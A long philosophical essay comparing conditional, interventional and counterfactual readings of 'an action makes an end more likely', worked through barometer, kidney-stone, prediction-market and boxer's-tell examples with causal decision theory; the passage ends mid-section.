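# What it means to say that an action raises the probability of an end: conditioning, intervention and counterfactuals

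## Three readings of "this action makes that end more likely"

People often justify an action by saying that it makes some end more likely. A student revises because it makes passing more likely, and a patient takes a drug because it makes recovery more likely. Neither action has to guarantee the result to be justified. Philosophers say that such an action promotes its end, and several accounts of practical reason explain promotion as raising the end's probability.

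The explanation depends on what "the probability of passing if she revises" means, and the phrase has three readings. It can mean the probability of a pass among the possibilities in which she revises. It can mean the probability of a pass if something from outside made her revise, whatever her own habits. Or it can mean the probability that she would pass in the situations most like the actual one in which she does revise. For exams, the three readings usually give the same answer about whether revising makes a pass more likely, which is probably why ordinary speech uses one phrase for all of them. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, have argued since the early 1970s about cases where the readings give different answers.

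### Means, ends and a schema

Philosophers use "means" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that a means need only have some chance of helping to bring about an end. The size of that chance matters. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. But he will very probably never write the review, so he seems to have less reason to accept than a colleague who would write it.

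Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, defines a means as an action that makes the end more probable than it would be under some baseline (for Bedke, the worst the agent could do). The bigger the increase, the more reason there is to act. Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions*, and Stephen Finlay, in *Confusion of Tongues*, also explain promotion through probability, though Finlay's formula runs from the end to the means.

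Bedke describes a case in which the action that most raises the probability of an end is not the one most likely to bring it about. A rogue state has launched a nuclear warhead, and one interceptor with an even chance of stopping it is already on its way. Firing a second interceptor would raise the chance of success to 0.75, since it has even odds of hitting if the first one misses. Sending an electromagnetic pulse would raise the chance only to 0.7. But the pulse has a 0.4 chance of disabling the warhead itself, because it acts before the first interceptor gets close, while the second interceptor has only a 0.25 chance of being needed and working. Bedke thinks there is most reason to fire the second interceptor. If he is right, the weight of a reason depends on how probable the action makes the end, not on how likely the action is to be what brings it about.

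Write E for the end and A for the action. The claim that A promotes E then has this form:

P(E, supposing A) > P(E, supposing the baseline)

The choice of baseline is a separate question, since an action can make an end more likely than doing nothing would but less likely than the best alternative would. Decision theorists disagree over the word "supposing". Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, shows that it has more than one sense by supposing the same proposition about Shakespeare in two ways. If we suppose that Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, then somebody else did, since the play exists. If we suppose instead that he hadn't written it, then very likely nobody would have.

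Grammar only partly settles which reading is meant. On a theory of if-clauses that David Lewis proposed in 1975 and Angelika Kratzer later generalised, the words "if she revises" in "she will probably pass if she revises" only restrict the possibilities over which "probably" ranges. The theory leaves open how they do so, and Schwarz points out that the two *Hamlet* sentences need two different kinds of restriction.

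Bedke faces the same difficulty, because his definition of a means depends on how the word "make" is read. On his account, an action must *make* the end more probable; it is not enough that the end is more probable given the action. Lin takes this making to be causal. Bedke finds that too restrictive and requires only that the probability be higher at least partly in virtue of the action.

### A barometer, and conditioning

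In this invented example, a seaside town has high air pressure on 50 days out of 100 and low pressure on the other 50. A rather poor barometer has a needle that points to either Fair or Rain. High pressure moves the needle to Fair 80% of the time, and low pressure does so 20% of the time. The evening stays dry on 90% of high-pressure days and 20% of low-pressure days, and every other evening has a storm. The needle has no effect on the weather.

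| Pressure | Needle | Days | Dry | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fair | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| High | Rain | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Low | Fair | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Low | Rain | 40 | 8 | 32 |

The end E is a dry evening, the action A is having the needle at Fair, and the baseline is having it at Rain. Does A promote E?

To condition on A is to keep only the possibilities in which A happens and rescale them so that they add up to one:

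P(E|A) = P(A and E) / P(A)

The needle points to Fair on 50 days, of which 38 are dry, so P(E|A) is 0.76. It points to Rain on the other 50, of which 17 are dry, so P(E|not-A) is 0.34. If "supposing" means conditioning, having the needle at Fair more than doubles the probability of a dry evening.

This is right as a guide to belief. Someone who glances at the barometer and sees Fair should be 76 per cent confident of a dry evening. But it is no reason to open the case and push the needle to Fair. In the table, the evening is dry on nine in ten high-pressure days whether the needle points to Fair (36 of 40) or to Rain (9 of 10), and on two in ten low-pressure days either way. The whole correlation comes from the pressure, which affects both the needle and the weather. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and it makes an action and an end correlate even if the action has no effect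 on the end.

Early theories of probabilistic causation faced the same problem. Weinberger's *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* describes Patrick Suppes's theory, in which an earlier event that raises the probability of a later one is a *prima facie* cause of it. It is a genuine cause only if no still earlier factor "screens off" the connection, as the pressure does here. In Weinberger's own example, a strong Belgian beer makes him happy tonight and gives him a headache tomorrow, so his happiness predicts the headache but doesn't cause it.

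### Intervention

If the trouble is that the needle carries news of the pressure, one remedy is to stop it carrying any. A causal model makes the remedy exact. It consists of a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a mechanism for each variable, in the form of an equation or a table of probabilities given that variable's direct causes. Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, use the standard rule that the probability of a complete state of the model is the product of these mechanisms. For the barometer the rule gives

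P(pressure, needle, weather) = P(pressure) × P(needle|pressure) × P(weather|pressure)

An intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(A), sets A from outside. To compute its result one deletes the arrows into A, drops A's own mechanism from the product, fixes A at the chosen value and leaves every other mechanism alone. For the barometer this means striking out the middle factor. Adding up over the two pressures then gives

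P(E|do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

Setting the needle to Rain gives 0.55 as well. The needle makes no difference, so on this reading A does not promote E.

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, lists what people would do if they used P(E|A) to choose their actions. They would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely, and tamper with barometers to prevent storms. The do-operator rules out both, but it can't be applied using the data alone. The hundred-day table doesn't show the direction of causation and would also fit a model in which the needle drives the pressure. Calculating the 0.55 therefore requires both the table and an assumption about what causes what.

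### Similarity, imaging and backtracking

The third reading uses the counterfactual "if A were done, E would happen", written A > E. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that A > E is true when E holds in the nearest possible world in which A is done, where a possible world is a complete way for things to have gone. Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) doesn't assume that there is a single nearest world. According to Lewis's summary in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, A > E is true when E holds in the A-worlds (worlds in which A is done) that are most similar overall to the actual world. If there is always a closer A-world, so that none are most similar, A > E is true when some A-world with E is closer than any A-world without it. No A-world differs from the actual world only in A, because two worlds can't differ in just one respect. If a barometer needle had stood at Fair on a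 day when it in fact stood at Rain, something else would have been different too, perhaps a nudge or a sticking pivot.

Imaging, which Lewis introduced in 1976, gives this idea a probabilistic form. Each world hands its probability to its nearest A-world, and one then adds up the probability that has landed on worlds with E:

P(E//A) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × (1 if E holds in the A-world nearest to w, otherwise 0)

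The double stroke is Schwarz's notation. If we treat each of the hundred days as a world with probability 0.01, the 50 Fair days stay unchanged, since a world in which A is done is its own nearest A-world. Each Rain day moves to a day with the same pressure and weather but with the needle at Fair. That adds 9 dry days and 1 stormy one from the high-pressure group, and 8 dry and 32 stormy from the low-pressure group. There are then 36 + 2 + 9 + 8 = 55 dry days, so P(E//A) is 0.55, and imaging on Rain also gives 0.55. Unlike conditioning, which leaves out the 50 Rain days, imaging keeps them and changes the needle.

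Simple imaging assumes that there is always a fact about what would have happened. Schwarz gives a reason to doubt this with the example of an untossed coin in his pocket. Even complete knowledge of the physical world might not settle whether it would have landed heads if he had tossed it. Peter Gärdenfors's generalised imaging of 1982 drops the assumption by allowing one world to spread its probability over several A-worlds, in this case about half to heads and half to tails. On Lewis's truth conditions, however, "it would have landed heads" is false if some of the closest tosses land tails, so the counterfactual's probability can be zero while generalised imaging gives heads one half. James Joyce proved that on a roughly Lewisian account P(A > E) can never exceed the imaged probability of E. When chance is involved, imaging looks like the better version of the similarity reading.

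The word "similar" raises a larger difficulty. The calculation above changed the needle and kept the pressure. But someone who trusts the barometer might say, "If the needle were at Fair, the pressure would have been high, and we'd be having a dry evening." This is a backtracking counterfactual, one that lets the past differ to explain how the supposed action came about. People accept such sentences all the time. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about sleeping eight hours, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. Had he got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Gebharter and colleagues mention "if the flag had been up, the King would have been in the castle", which is grammatically a counterfactual but clearly expresses what the flag is evidence for.

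Backtracking restores the correlation. Suppose each Rain day moves to the whole collection of Fair days, in the proportions in which they occur, instead of to a day with the same pressure. The Rain days then contribute 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38. The Fair days stay put and contribute another 0.38, so P(E//A) is 0.76, the same as the conditional probability.

For decisions, then, we have to specify a reading that does not backtrack. On the usual one, which Schwarz describes, the relevant worlds match the actual one until shortly before the action, diverge just enough to let it happen, and then follow the actual laws. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, by Gallow, describes the same reading as holding fixed the factors that are causally independent of the choice. Described this way, the similarity reading uses causal knowledge much as the intervention reading does, and Gebharter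 and colleagues argue that generalised imaging needs a full account of causation to guide it. At least for the barometer, I think it is more natural to explain closeness by causation than the reverse. Worlds with the same pressure count as close because the needle doesn't affect the pressure.

### Where the causal readings came from

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability if one performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls the outcome's conditional probability given the act a "handy" interpretation of that weight, since probability theory already supplies it. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor that Robert Nozick published in 1969, led philosophers to doubt this interpretation.

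In *Letter to David Lewis*, written on 21 May 1972, Stalnaker (1980) proposed weighting each outcome S by P(A > S) instead of P(S|A). An act can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, and he wrote that "only an ostrich" would count that as any sort of reason to act, since doing so would mean knowingly changing the evidence but not the facts. He added that the dependence between an act and an outcome may have both a causal and a non-causal part, which may reinforce each other or cancel. If they cancel, an action that promotes its end will show no correlation with it, and conditioning will miss the effect.

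Stalnaker's substitution changes something only if the probability of a conditional differs from a conditional probability. For the ordinary indicative "if", written →, many had hoped that the two were equal, so that P(A → E) = P(E|A). Lewis proved in 1976 that they cannot be in general, and he restated the result ten years later in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*: outside trivial cases, no uniform interpretation of → makes the equation hold. The proof is short. Suppose that the equation holds for every rational probability function, and that conditioning a rational function on new information yields another rational one. Divide the probability of the conditional according to whether E is true:

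P(A → E) = P(A → E|E) × P(E) + P(A → E|not-E) × P(not-E)

The equation also applies to the probabilities of a rational person who has learned E, so P(A → E|E) equals P(E|A and E), which is 1. Likewise, P(A → E|not-E) equals P(E|A and not-E), which is 0. Averaging these two values, weighted by P(E) and P(not-E), gives P(A → E) = P(E), and by the original equation P(E|A) = P(E). No action would then change the probability of any end, provided that A with E and A without E both have nonzero probability. For the barometer, 0.76 would have to equal 0.55.

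Lewis's proof concerns the indicative conditional. Briggs, Williams and Leitgeb later independently gave similar arguments against equating P(E//A) with the probability of the counterfactual. Schwarz argues that none of the three succeeds, but he thinks they show that the link between counterfactual supposition and ordinary probability is less direct than one might have hoped.

Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed Stalnaker's proposal and gave the two weightings separate names. With u for the utility of an outcome, and the sums running over the possible states S:

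V(A) = Σ P(S|A) × u(A and S)

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A and S)

V measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and U measures how well the act would serve the agent's goals. Evidential decision theory ranks options by V. Causal decision theory ranks them by U, or by some other quantity whose probabilities track the act's effects. The barometer example alone does not decide between the two theories. An evidential decision theorist can reply that a person who pushes the needle knows she is pushing it, and so should condition on "I push the needle to Fair", which is no sign of high pressure. This reply works for barometers but is harder to give when the agent's own inclination to act correlates with the end.

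Lewis's version of causal decision theory, from 1981, avoids counterfactuals in its formula. It uses dependency hypotheses, each a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her options. One conditions on the act within each hypothesis K and averages with the hypotheses' present probabilities:

P(E//A) = Σ P(K) × P(E|A and K)

The barometer case has two hypotheses worth considering. Either the evening will be dry wherever the needle points (probability 0.55), or it will be stormy wherever the needle points (0.45). The act changes neither probability, so the probability of a dry evening is again 0.55.

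Pearl came to the do-operator from a different problem, predicting the effects of actions from data. He objects that Lewis's similarity may vary from person to person, whereas a causal model draws on what people know about how variables interact. He also claims that research on causal models has settled what should replace P(E|A). That seems right about how to compute an action's effect once one has a model, but whether an agent should always choose by that effect is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry lists several philosophers who deny that causal decision theory gives the correct choice in Newcomb's problem.

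### When the readings agree

Schwarz gives an exact condition for conditioning and counterfactual supposition to agree, on the assumption that supposing something already certain changes nothing. P(E|A) equals P(E//A) if and only if P(E//A) is independent of A, meaning that learning that A is done does not change one's estimate of what A would lead to. The barometer fails this condition because P(E//A) is 0.55 before anyone looks at it and 0.76 after someone learns that the needle is at Fair. If a coin toss decides where the needle points, Fair days and Rain days have the same mix of pressures, so the condition holds and all three readings of the claim give 0.55.

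Intervention agrees with conditioning when no confounder links the action to the end and the end does not influence the action. Intervention agrees with non-backtracking similarity when the closest worlds keep the same facts and mechanisms as the causal model. Two readings can also match for one end and differ for another. Gebharter and colleagues describe Alice, an office worker who supposes that the fire alarm goes off. In their model, the probability of a fire is 0.005, and the alarm often sounds without one. If Alice conditions on the alarm, the probability of a fire rises to 0.032 and that of an evacuation to 0.98. If she treats the alarm as the result of an intervention, the probability of an evacuation is still 0.98, but that of a fire stays at 0.005.

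The student who revises falls between these cases. Suppose diligent students revise more and also listen better in class. Revising may well raise the probability of a pass on every reading, but the increase found by conditioning is partly due to the listening. On an account like Bedke's, where the strength of a reason depends on how much the action raises the probability of the end, a student who relies on conditioning is right that she has a reason to revise but overestimates its strength.

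## Kidney stones and prediction markets: actions that others chose for reasons we cannot see

Conditioning can mislead us about the direction of an effect as well as its size, as in a well-known comparison of treatments for kidney stones. In *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy, and extracorporeal shockwave lithotripsy*, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones were gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Open surgery, in which a surgeon exposes the kidney to remove the stones, succeeded for 273 of 350 patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole method that removes them through a small cut in the skin, succeeded for 289 of 350.

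Let the end E be a successful treatment, the action A open surgery, and the baseline the keyhole method. The probability of success is 0.78 given open surgery and 0.83 given the keyhole method, so on the conditioning reading open surgery makes success less likely. But *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) also gives the original study's results by stone size, and open surgery has the higher success rate for both small and large stones.

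| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole method |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) uses the kidney data to illustrate it. Bottou explains in *Confounding* that the doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications unless the stones were very large. Large stones are harder to clear by either method, and they made up 75% of the open cases but only 23% of the keyhole cases, which is why keyhole surgery did better overall.

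### Adjusting for stone size

Suppose that stone size influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, that the treatment also influences the outcome, and that nothing else matters to both. The product rule for causal models then gives

P(size, treatment, outcome) = P(size) × P(treatment|size) × P(outcome|size, treatment)

An intervention that gives everyone open surgery deletes the middle factor, which describes how the doctors chose. Adding up over the sizes s leaves the adjustment formula:

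P(E|do(A)) = Σ P(E|A and s) × P(s)

Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (0.51) and 343 had large ones (0.49), so

P(E|do(open)) = 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833

P(E|do(keyhole)) = 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779

On the intervention reading, open surgery raises the chance of success by about five percentage points. Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim (2021), in *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*, reach nearly the same figures through a longer derivation that makes the assumptions explicit. They start from Σ P(E|s and do(A)) × P(s|do(A)), which holds for any model. Since an operation can't change how big the stone was beforehand, P(s|do(A)) equals P(s). If size is the only confounder, then among patients with stones of the same size, the chance of success is the same whether a doctor chose the treatment or an intervention imposed it, so P(E|s and do(A)) equals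 P(E|A and s).

Ordinary conditioning averages the same success rates with different weights:

P(E|A) = Σ P(E|A and s) × P(s|A)

For open surgery the weights are 0.25 for small stones and 0.75 for large ones, and for the keyhole method they are 0.77 and 0.23. The adjustment formula uses the same mix of patients for both treatments.

The calculation also assumes that the success rates would stay the same if doctors chose procedures differently. Bottou's invariance assumption is that the way success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure doesn't change with the policy for choosing procedures. Given that assumption, we can work out the results of policies that no hospital followed. Using open surgery only for large stones would succeed about 80% of the time. That is three percentage points worse than using it for everyone, but it would serve another end, avoiding complications,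 by sparing half the patients a major operation.

### Confounding and probability raising

Other things besides stone size affect whether a treatment works, but the adjustment formula doesn't have to include them all. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, stresses that researchers need to include only the common causes of the variables they study. A patient's age might strongly affect recovery, but it confounds the comparison only if it also affected which treatment the doctors chose.

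Earlier philosophers required much more. According to Weinberger, on Nancy Cartwright's 1979 account C causes E only if C raises the probability of E in every background context. A context fixes all the other causes of E except those that C itself produces. One rare type of patient for whom the keyhole method works better would then refute the claim that open surgery causes success. Brian Skyrms required only that a cause raise the probability in some contexts and lower it in none. John Dupré accepted an average effect, which Ellery Eells called "a sorry excuse for a causal concept".

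Weinberger argues that these philosophers cared so much about probability raising because they had no adequate theory of confounding. They knew roughly which variables to hold fixed, but they took their task to be finding the contexts in which a cause raises the probability of its effect. On the graphical approach, the task is to work out from causal assumptions whether an expression such as Σ P(E|A and s) × P(s) measures the effect without bias. One can settle that before seeing any data, and the answer would be the same if open surgery turned out to be worse, or to help with small stones and harm with large ones. Someone deciding whether A promotes E still needs to know whether the effect is positive, and learns this by calculating the value of the expression.

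A purely statistical definition of a confounder is also inadequate. In *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, a letter replying to Julious and Mullee, Charig (1995) quotes their definition that confounding occurs when a third variable is strongly associated with both the exposure and the outcome. Blood loss during an operation could easily fit that definition, but it is an effect of the operation, and adjusting for it could remove part of the effect we want to measure.

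### What would have happened to one patient

Suppose a patient with a large stone had the keyhole method and it failed, and we ask whether open surgery would have worked. The similarity reading holds the stone's size fixed, because the closest worlds diverge from the actual one only shortly before the choice of operation, when the stone is already large. A small late difference, such as another surgeon being on duty, is enough to change the operation. The stone's size could vary only in a backtracking counterfactual, as when a nurse says of a patient with a small stone, "If they had opened her up, it would have been a big one."

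Generalised imaging gives the same result as the adjustment formula here. The 350 patients who had open surgery stay where they are, with 273 successes. Each of the other 350 moves to worlds with the same stone size and open surgery, which adds 270 × 0.931 + 80 × 0.730, or about 310 successes. The total is 583 out of 700, or 0.833.

We can't use this average for the patient whose keyhole operation failed. The closest worlds in which she has open surgery also keep whatever else about her made the keyhole method fail, and no table can show how she would have done with the other operation. Out of 100 patients with large stones, the keyhole method would succeed for about 69 and open surgery for about 73. Open surgery might work for all of those 69 and only 4 of the 31 failures, or it might work for all 31 failures and only 42 of the other 69. Both possibilities fit the data, so the probability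 that open surgery would have worked for her could be below 15% or as high as 100%. Before the operation, when nobody knows whether the keyhole method will fail, the probability that open surgery would work for her is 73%.

### The evidentialist's reply

An evidential decision theorist doesn't have to prefer the keyhole method. A doctor normally knows the size of the stone, and so should condition on it. For a large stone she compares 0.73 for open surgery with 0.69 for the keyhole method, and for a small one 0.93 with 0.87. She gets the right answer both times without using the do-operator. On this view, the mistake was to take the success rate among patients whom other doctors had picked for open surgery and use it as her own probability of success.

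The case where the doctor doesn't know the stone's size is a harder test. Pearl says that people who chose by conditioning would recommend a drug to men and to women but not to patients whose gender they didn't know. A doctor who would recommend open surgery for small stones and for large ones, but who used the bottom row of the table and recommended the keyhole method when she didn't know the size, would make the same mistake.

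The evidentialist can avoid this too. If the doctor has no information about the stone's size, her choice can't depend on it, so choosing open surgery is no evidence that the stone is large. For her own act, P(large|A) equals P(large), which is 0.49. Conditioning then uses the same weights as the adjustment formula and gives 0.833 for open surgery and 0.779 for the alternative.

I think the reply succeeds, at least for kidney stones. But it relies on the doctor knowing why her colleagues chose as they did and that their success rates for each stone size will carry over to her own patients, and the table shows neither. An evidentialist can treat these as ordinary beliefs that shape her probabilities, while leaving causation out of her decision rule. As with the barometer, the reply would be harder to give if the doctor's own inclination were evidence about the patient's condition, for example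 if she leaned towards open surgery because she had half-noticed a sign that the patient was very ill.

### Confounders that nobody recorded

Bottou suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both which treatment patients received and how well it went. Nobody knows whether accounting for this would reverse the conclusion again.

Part of open surgery's lead may be due to where the stones were rather than how surgeons removed them. *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention* (Loukas and Chung, 2023) breaks down open surgery by type of operation. It leaves out ureterolithotomy, the removal of stones from the tube between the kidney and the bladder, and its figures cover 307 of the 350 open operations. Subtracting these from the totals shows that the other 43 were all for small stones and all succeeded. Without them, open surgery succeeds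 for 38 of 44 small stones (86%), which is no better than the keyhole method's 87%. The adjusted success rates become 79% for open surgery and 77% for the keyhole method.

If we assume nothing about the confounders, the data put only wide bounds on each treatment's success rate. If all 700 patients had received open surgery, the 350 who actually received it would still contribute 273 successes, but the other 350 could contribute any number from 0 to 350. The overall success rate could therefore be anywhere from 39% to 89%. For the keyhole method, the same reasoning gives 41% to 91%.

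Splitting the table by a variable that merely tracks the confounder may not remove the confounding. Bottou and colleagues found that users of the search engine Bing clicked the second advertisement on a page more often when the top one had a high estimated chance of a click (7.5% of pages against 6.2%). When they split the pages by the second advertisement's own estimate, the comparison reversed in both groups. The most likely confounder is what the user was looking for, which the estimate reflects only partly. Bottou and colleagues warn that other unknown confounders might reverse the result again.

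Researchers disagree about how far careful measurement can solve the problem. Papineau reports that epidemiologists and social scientists often think a good choice of variables is enough, whereas enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials. In these trials, a coin toss or similar chance process decides which treatment each patient gets, so the choice can't be affected by the size of the stone, the surgeon's experience or any factor that nobody has thought of. Randomisation thus removes the actual influences that the arrows into A represent, which makes P(E|A) equal to P(E|do(A)).

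That equality holds for the underlying probabilities, but a small trial can be unbalanced by chance. In a 1948 trial of the antibiotic streptomycin with 107 tuberculosis patients, the streptomycin group happened to include more patients in poor condition. Loukas and Chung estimate that the drug multiplied the odds of improvement by 4.6 without correcting for this imbalance, and by 6.1 with the correction.

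### Prices that depend on a decision

Conditional prediction markets raise the same problem for decisions that nobody has made yet. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event E happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. In a conditional market, the organiser cancels all trades and returns the money unless a particular action A goes ahead. Traders therefore gain or lose money only if A happens, and the price estimates P(E|A). In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such prices to advise decisions, and he later called the idea's application to government futarchy.

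The blogger Dynomight (2025) objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that decision-makers need P(E|do(A)) instead. Dynomight imagines that Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, consults markets on the company's future share price before deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. A low price given a firing might only reflect traders' belief that Musk would be fired if the share price fell. Scheduling the decision for next week and betting on the share price six months later helps with this problem. But suppose traders have heard a rumour that Denholm now hates Musk and might wreck the company to ruin him. Firing him would then be evidence that the rumour is true, which could lower the market's estimate even if a new chief executive would do a better job.

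Some invented numbers show how this can reverse the ranking. Let E be a rise in the share price.

| Chair | Probability | Fires the chief executive | Rise if fired | Rise if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Not hostile | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Firing raises the probability of E by five percentage points whether or not the chair is hostile. But two-thirds of firings happen under a hostile chair, when E is less likely, so P(E|fired) is 0.35, while P(E|kept) is 0.48. Adjusting for hostility gives E a probability of 0.49 if the person is fired and 0.44 if kept.

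Hostility plays the same role here as stone size did, except that traders can't observe it. The chair can, and the evidentialist's reply applies to her. If she knows she isn't hostile, she should compare 0.55 with 0.50 rather than use the market's 0.35, because traders know less about her than she does.

### Would it help to obey the market?

If the board promised to do whatever the market favoured, the chair's motives would no longer matter. Dynomight argues that information reaching the market before it closes can still confound the prices. In his example, the organisers will flip whichever of two coins has the more expensive contract, pay $1 if it lands heads, and cancel the trades on the other coin. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads.

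Coin A is the better one to flip. But suppose that, before the market closes, everyone will learn whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and the organisers will flip it. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organisers won't flip it, and traders will get their money back. Before anyone learns which it is, P(heads|B is flipped) is therefore close to 1, although P(heads|do(flip B)) is 0.59. Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market, and traders bid coin B far above coin A. By the close, a day after the organisers revealed how B lands, the prices reflected the effects of flipping each coin.

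Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the early price is badly biased. He calls this decision selection bias and says it arises when a decision depends on information that arrives after traders set the price. His remedies are to let people with inside information trade and to announce the timing of a decision just before it is made. These should work to the extent that the price reflects everything relevant that affects the decision. If the chair's own trades revealed whether she was hostile, the prices in the invented example would rank firing above keeping whether she was hostile or not. But a hostile chair might have good reason not to reveal her hostility.

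A commenter on Dynomight's post made a related defence. The refund protects traders only while an option looks unlikely to win, so the prices of unlikely options may be wrong while the market still picks the best one. Dynomight's later version of the coin market is a counterexample. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market at once, and a 2 reveals the truth about coin B. Each is equally likely to come first. If coin B is the more expensive one and the market ends first, the organisers flip it whichever way it lands. If the truth comes out first, they flip it only if it lands heads. Then

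P(heads|B is flipped) = 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74

Coin B therefore costs 74 cents and coin A 60 cents, so if the market ends before the truth is known, the organisers flip the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But coin B would still be more expensive if coin A had a 70% chance of heads, and the mistake would then lower the chance by eleven points. Hanson would hold a separate market just before each possible decision time, with waiting as a third option. No news could arrive between the price and the decision, so the price of flipping B now should be 59 cents.

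Paying traders differently wouldn't solve the problem. Dynomight proves that if trades are cancelled below some price, no payout formula makes people always bid their true estimates. Two traders might agree about everything that would happen if the trades stand but disagree about how the coin would land if they are cancelled. They would expect the same payments from any formula, so they would make the same bids despite their different estimates. As with the kidney patient, nobody observes the outcome of the option not taken.

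Traders can also manipulate the prices. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* discusses using markets to decide on proposals by their expected effect on a digital token's value. It describes ways for a proposer to make the token's price conditional on acceptance higher than its price conditional on rejection without creating matching value for its holders, and concludes that such a system still needs human reviewers.

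### Leaving some decisions to chance

Randomising decisions can let us read the prices causally, as it does in medicine. Dynomight had already suggested this in a 2022 post, *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and Hanson agrees that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the bias. The board might announce that it will leave one decision in a hundred to a coin toss and cancel all trades on the rest. A firing decided by the toss would not be evidence of hostility. In the invented example, the prices would then match the probabilities under intervention, at 49 cents for firing and 44 cents for keeping.

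It matters that trades stand only for the random decisions. If the board used a coin in one case out of ten but let all trades stand, most firings would still come from deliberate choices. The prices would be about 38 cents for firing and 48 cents for keeping, still in the wrong order.

The method has drawbacks. The board must be willing to follow a coin flip, even when one option looks much worse. Traders also have little reason to research the question or tie up their money if trades rarely stand. An organiser with a thousand questions could reduce this second problem by announcing that it will cancel all but one randomly chosen market, which would let traders use the same money in all of them. Finally, investors might react differently to a chief executive's dismissal if they knew that a coin flip had decided it. The price would then correctly estimate the effect of firing by lottery,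 but not the effect of an ordinary firing.

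## The boxer's tell and the smoker's gene: one's own act as a symptom

In the kidney and share-price cases, the misleading correlation came from other people's choices. It can also come from the agent's own behaviour, when an action is a symptom of, say, an intention or a gene, and the intention or gene affects the end but the action does not.

Bedke discusses an example of Niko Kolodny's about a boxer who wants to land a punch. The boxer has a "tell", a sign he gives whenever he is about to throw one. He is more likely to land a punch when he shows the tell than when he doesn't, but showing it is not a means of landing a punch.

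### Numbers for the boxer

Suppose the tell is a dropped shoulder, and take 100 moments from a fight. These numbers are invented.

| Decides to punch | Shoulder | Moments | Punches landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Drops | 40 | 20 |
| Yes | Still | 0 | none thrown |
| No | Drops | 10 | 0 |
| No | Still | 50 | 0 |

The end E is landing a punch, the action A is dropping the shoulder, and the baseline is keeping it still. The boxer drops the shoulder at 50 moments and lands a punch at 20 of them, so P(E|A) is 0.4. No punch lands when the shoulder stays still, so P(E|not-A) is 0.

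To intervene on the shoulder, we delete the arrow into it from the decision to punch. The boxer still decides to punch at 40 moments out of 100, so

P(E|do(A)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2

To calculate P(E|do(not-A)), we need to know how often he would land a punch thrown with a still shoulder, but he never threw one, so we have to assume a rate. We could calculate every success rate in the adjustment formula from the kidney data, because they included patients with each size of stone under both treatments. If the boxer's opponent never notices the tell, punches should land half the time without it too, and P(E|do(not-A)) is also 0.2. But if the opponent has learned to read the tell, perhaps 70% of punches would land without it. P(E|do(not-A)) is then 0.28, and dropping the shoulder makes a hit less likely, even though every hit in the table came with a dropped shoulder.

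The similarity reading gives the same figures. Imaging on A leaves the 50 dropped-shoulder moments alone and moves each of the other 50 to a world in which the shoulder drops but the boxer still hasn't decided to punch. That adds no hits, so P(E//A) is 0.2. Imaging on not-A gives 0.2 or 0.28, again depending on the opponent. A trainer who says "if his shoulder had dropped, he'd have been about to punch" is backtracking. Picking the closest worlds that way moves each of the other 50 moments to a world in which the boxer is about to punch, and half of those punches land. That adds 25 hits to the 20 from the dropped-shoulder moments, so P(E//A) rises to 0.45.

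### Helping to bring about the end

Anyone who explains what a means is in terms of probability has to exclude the tell. Bedke points out that a means must be something the agent controls, which rules out an involuntary twitch. But he accepts that a boxer might control his tell, and that even then it wouldn't seem to be a means.

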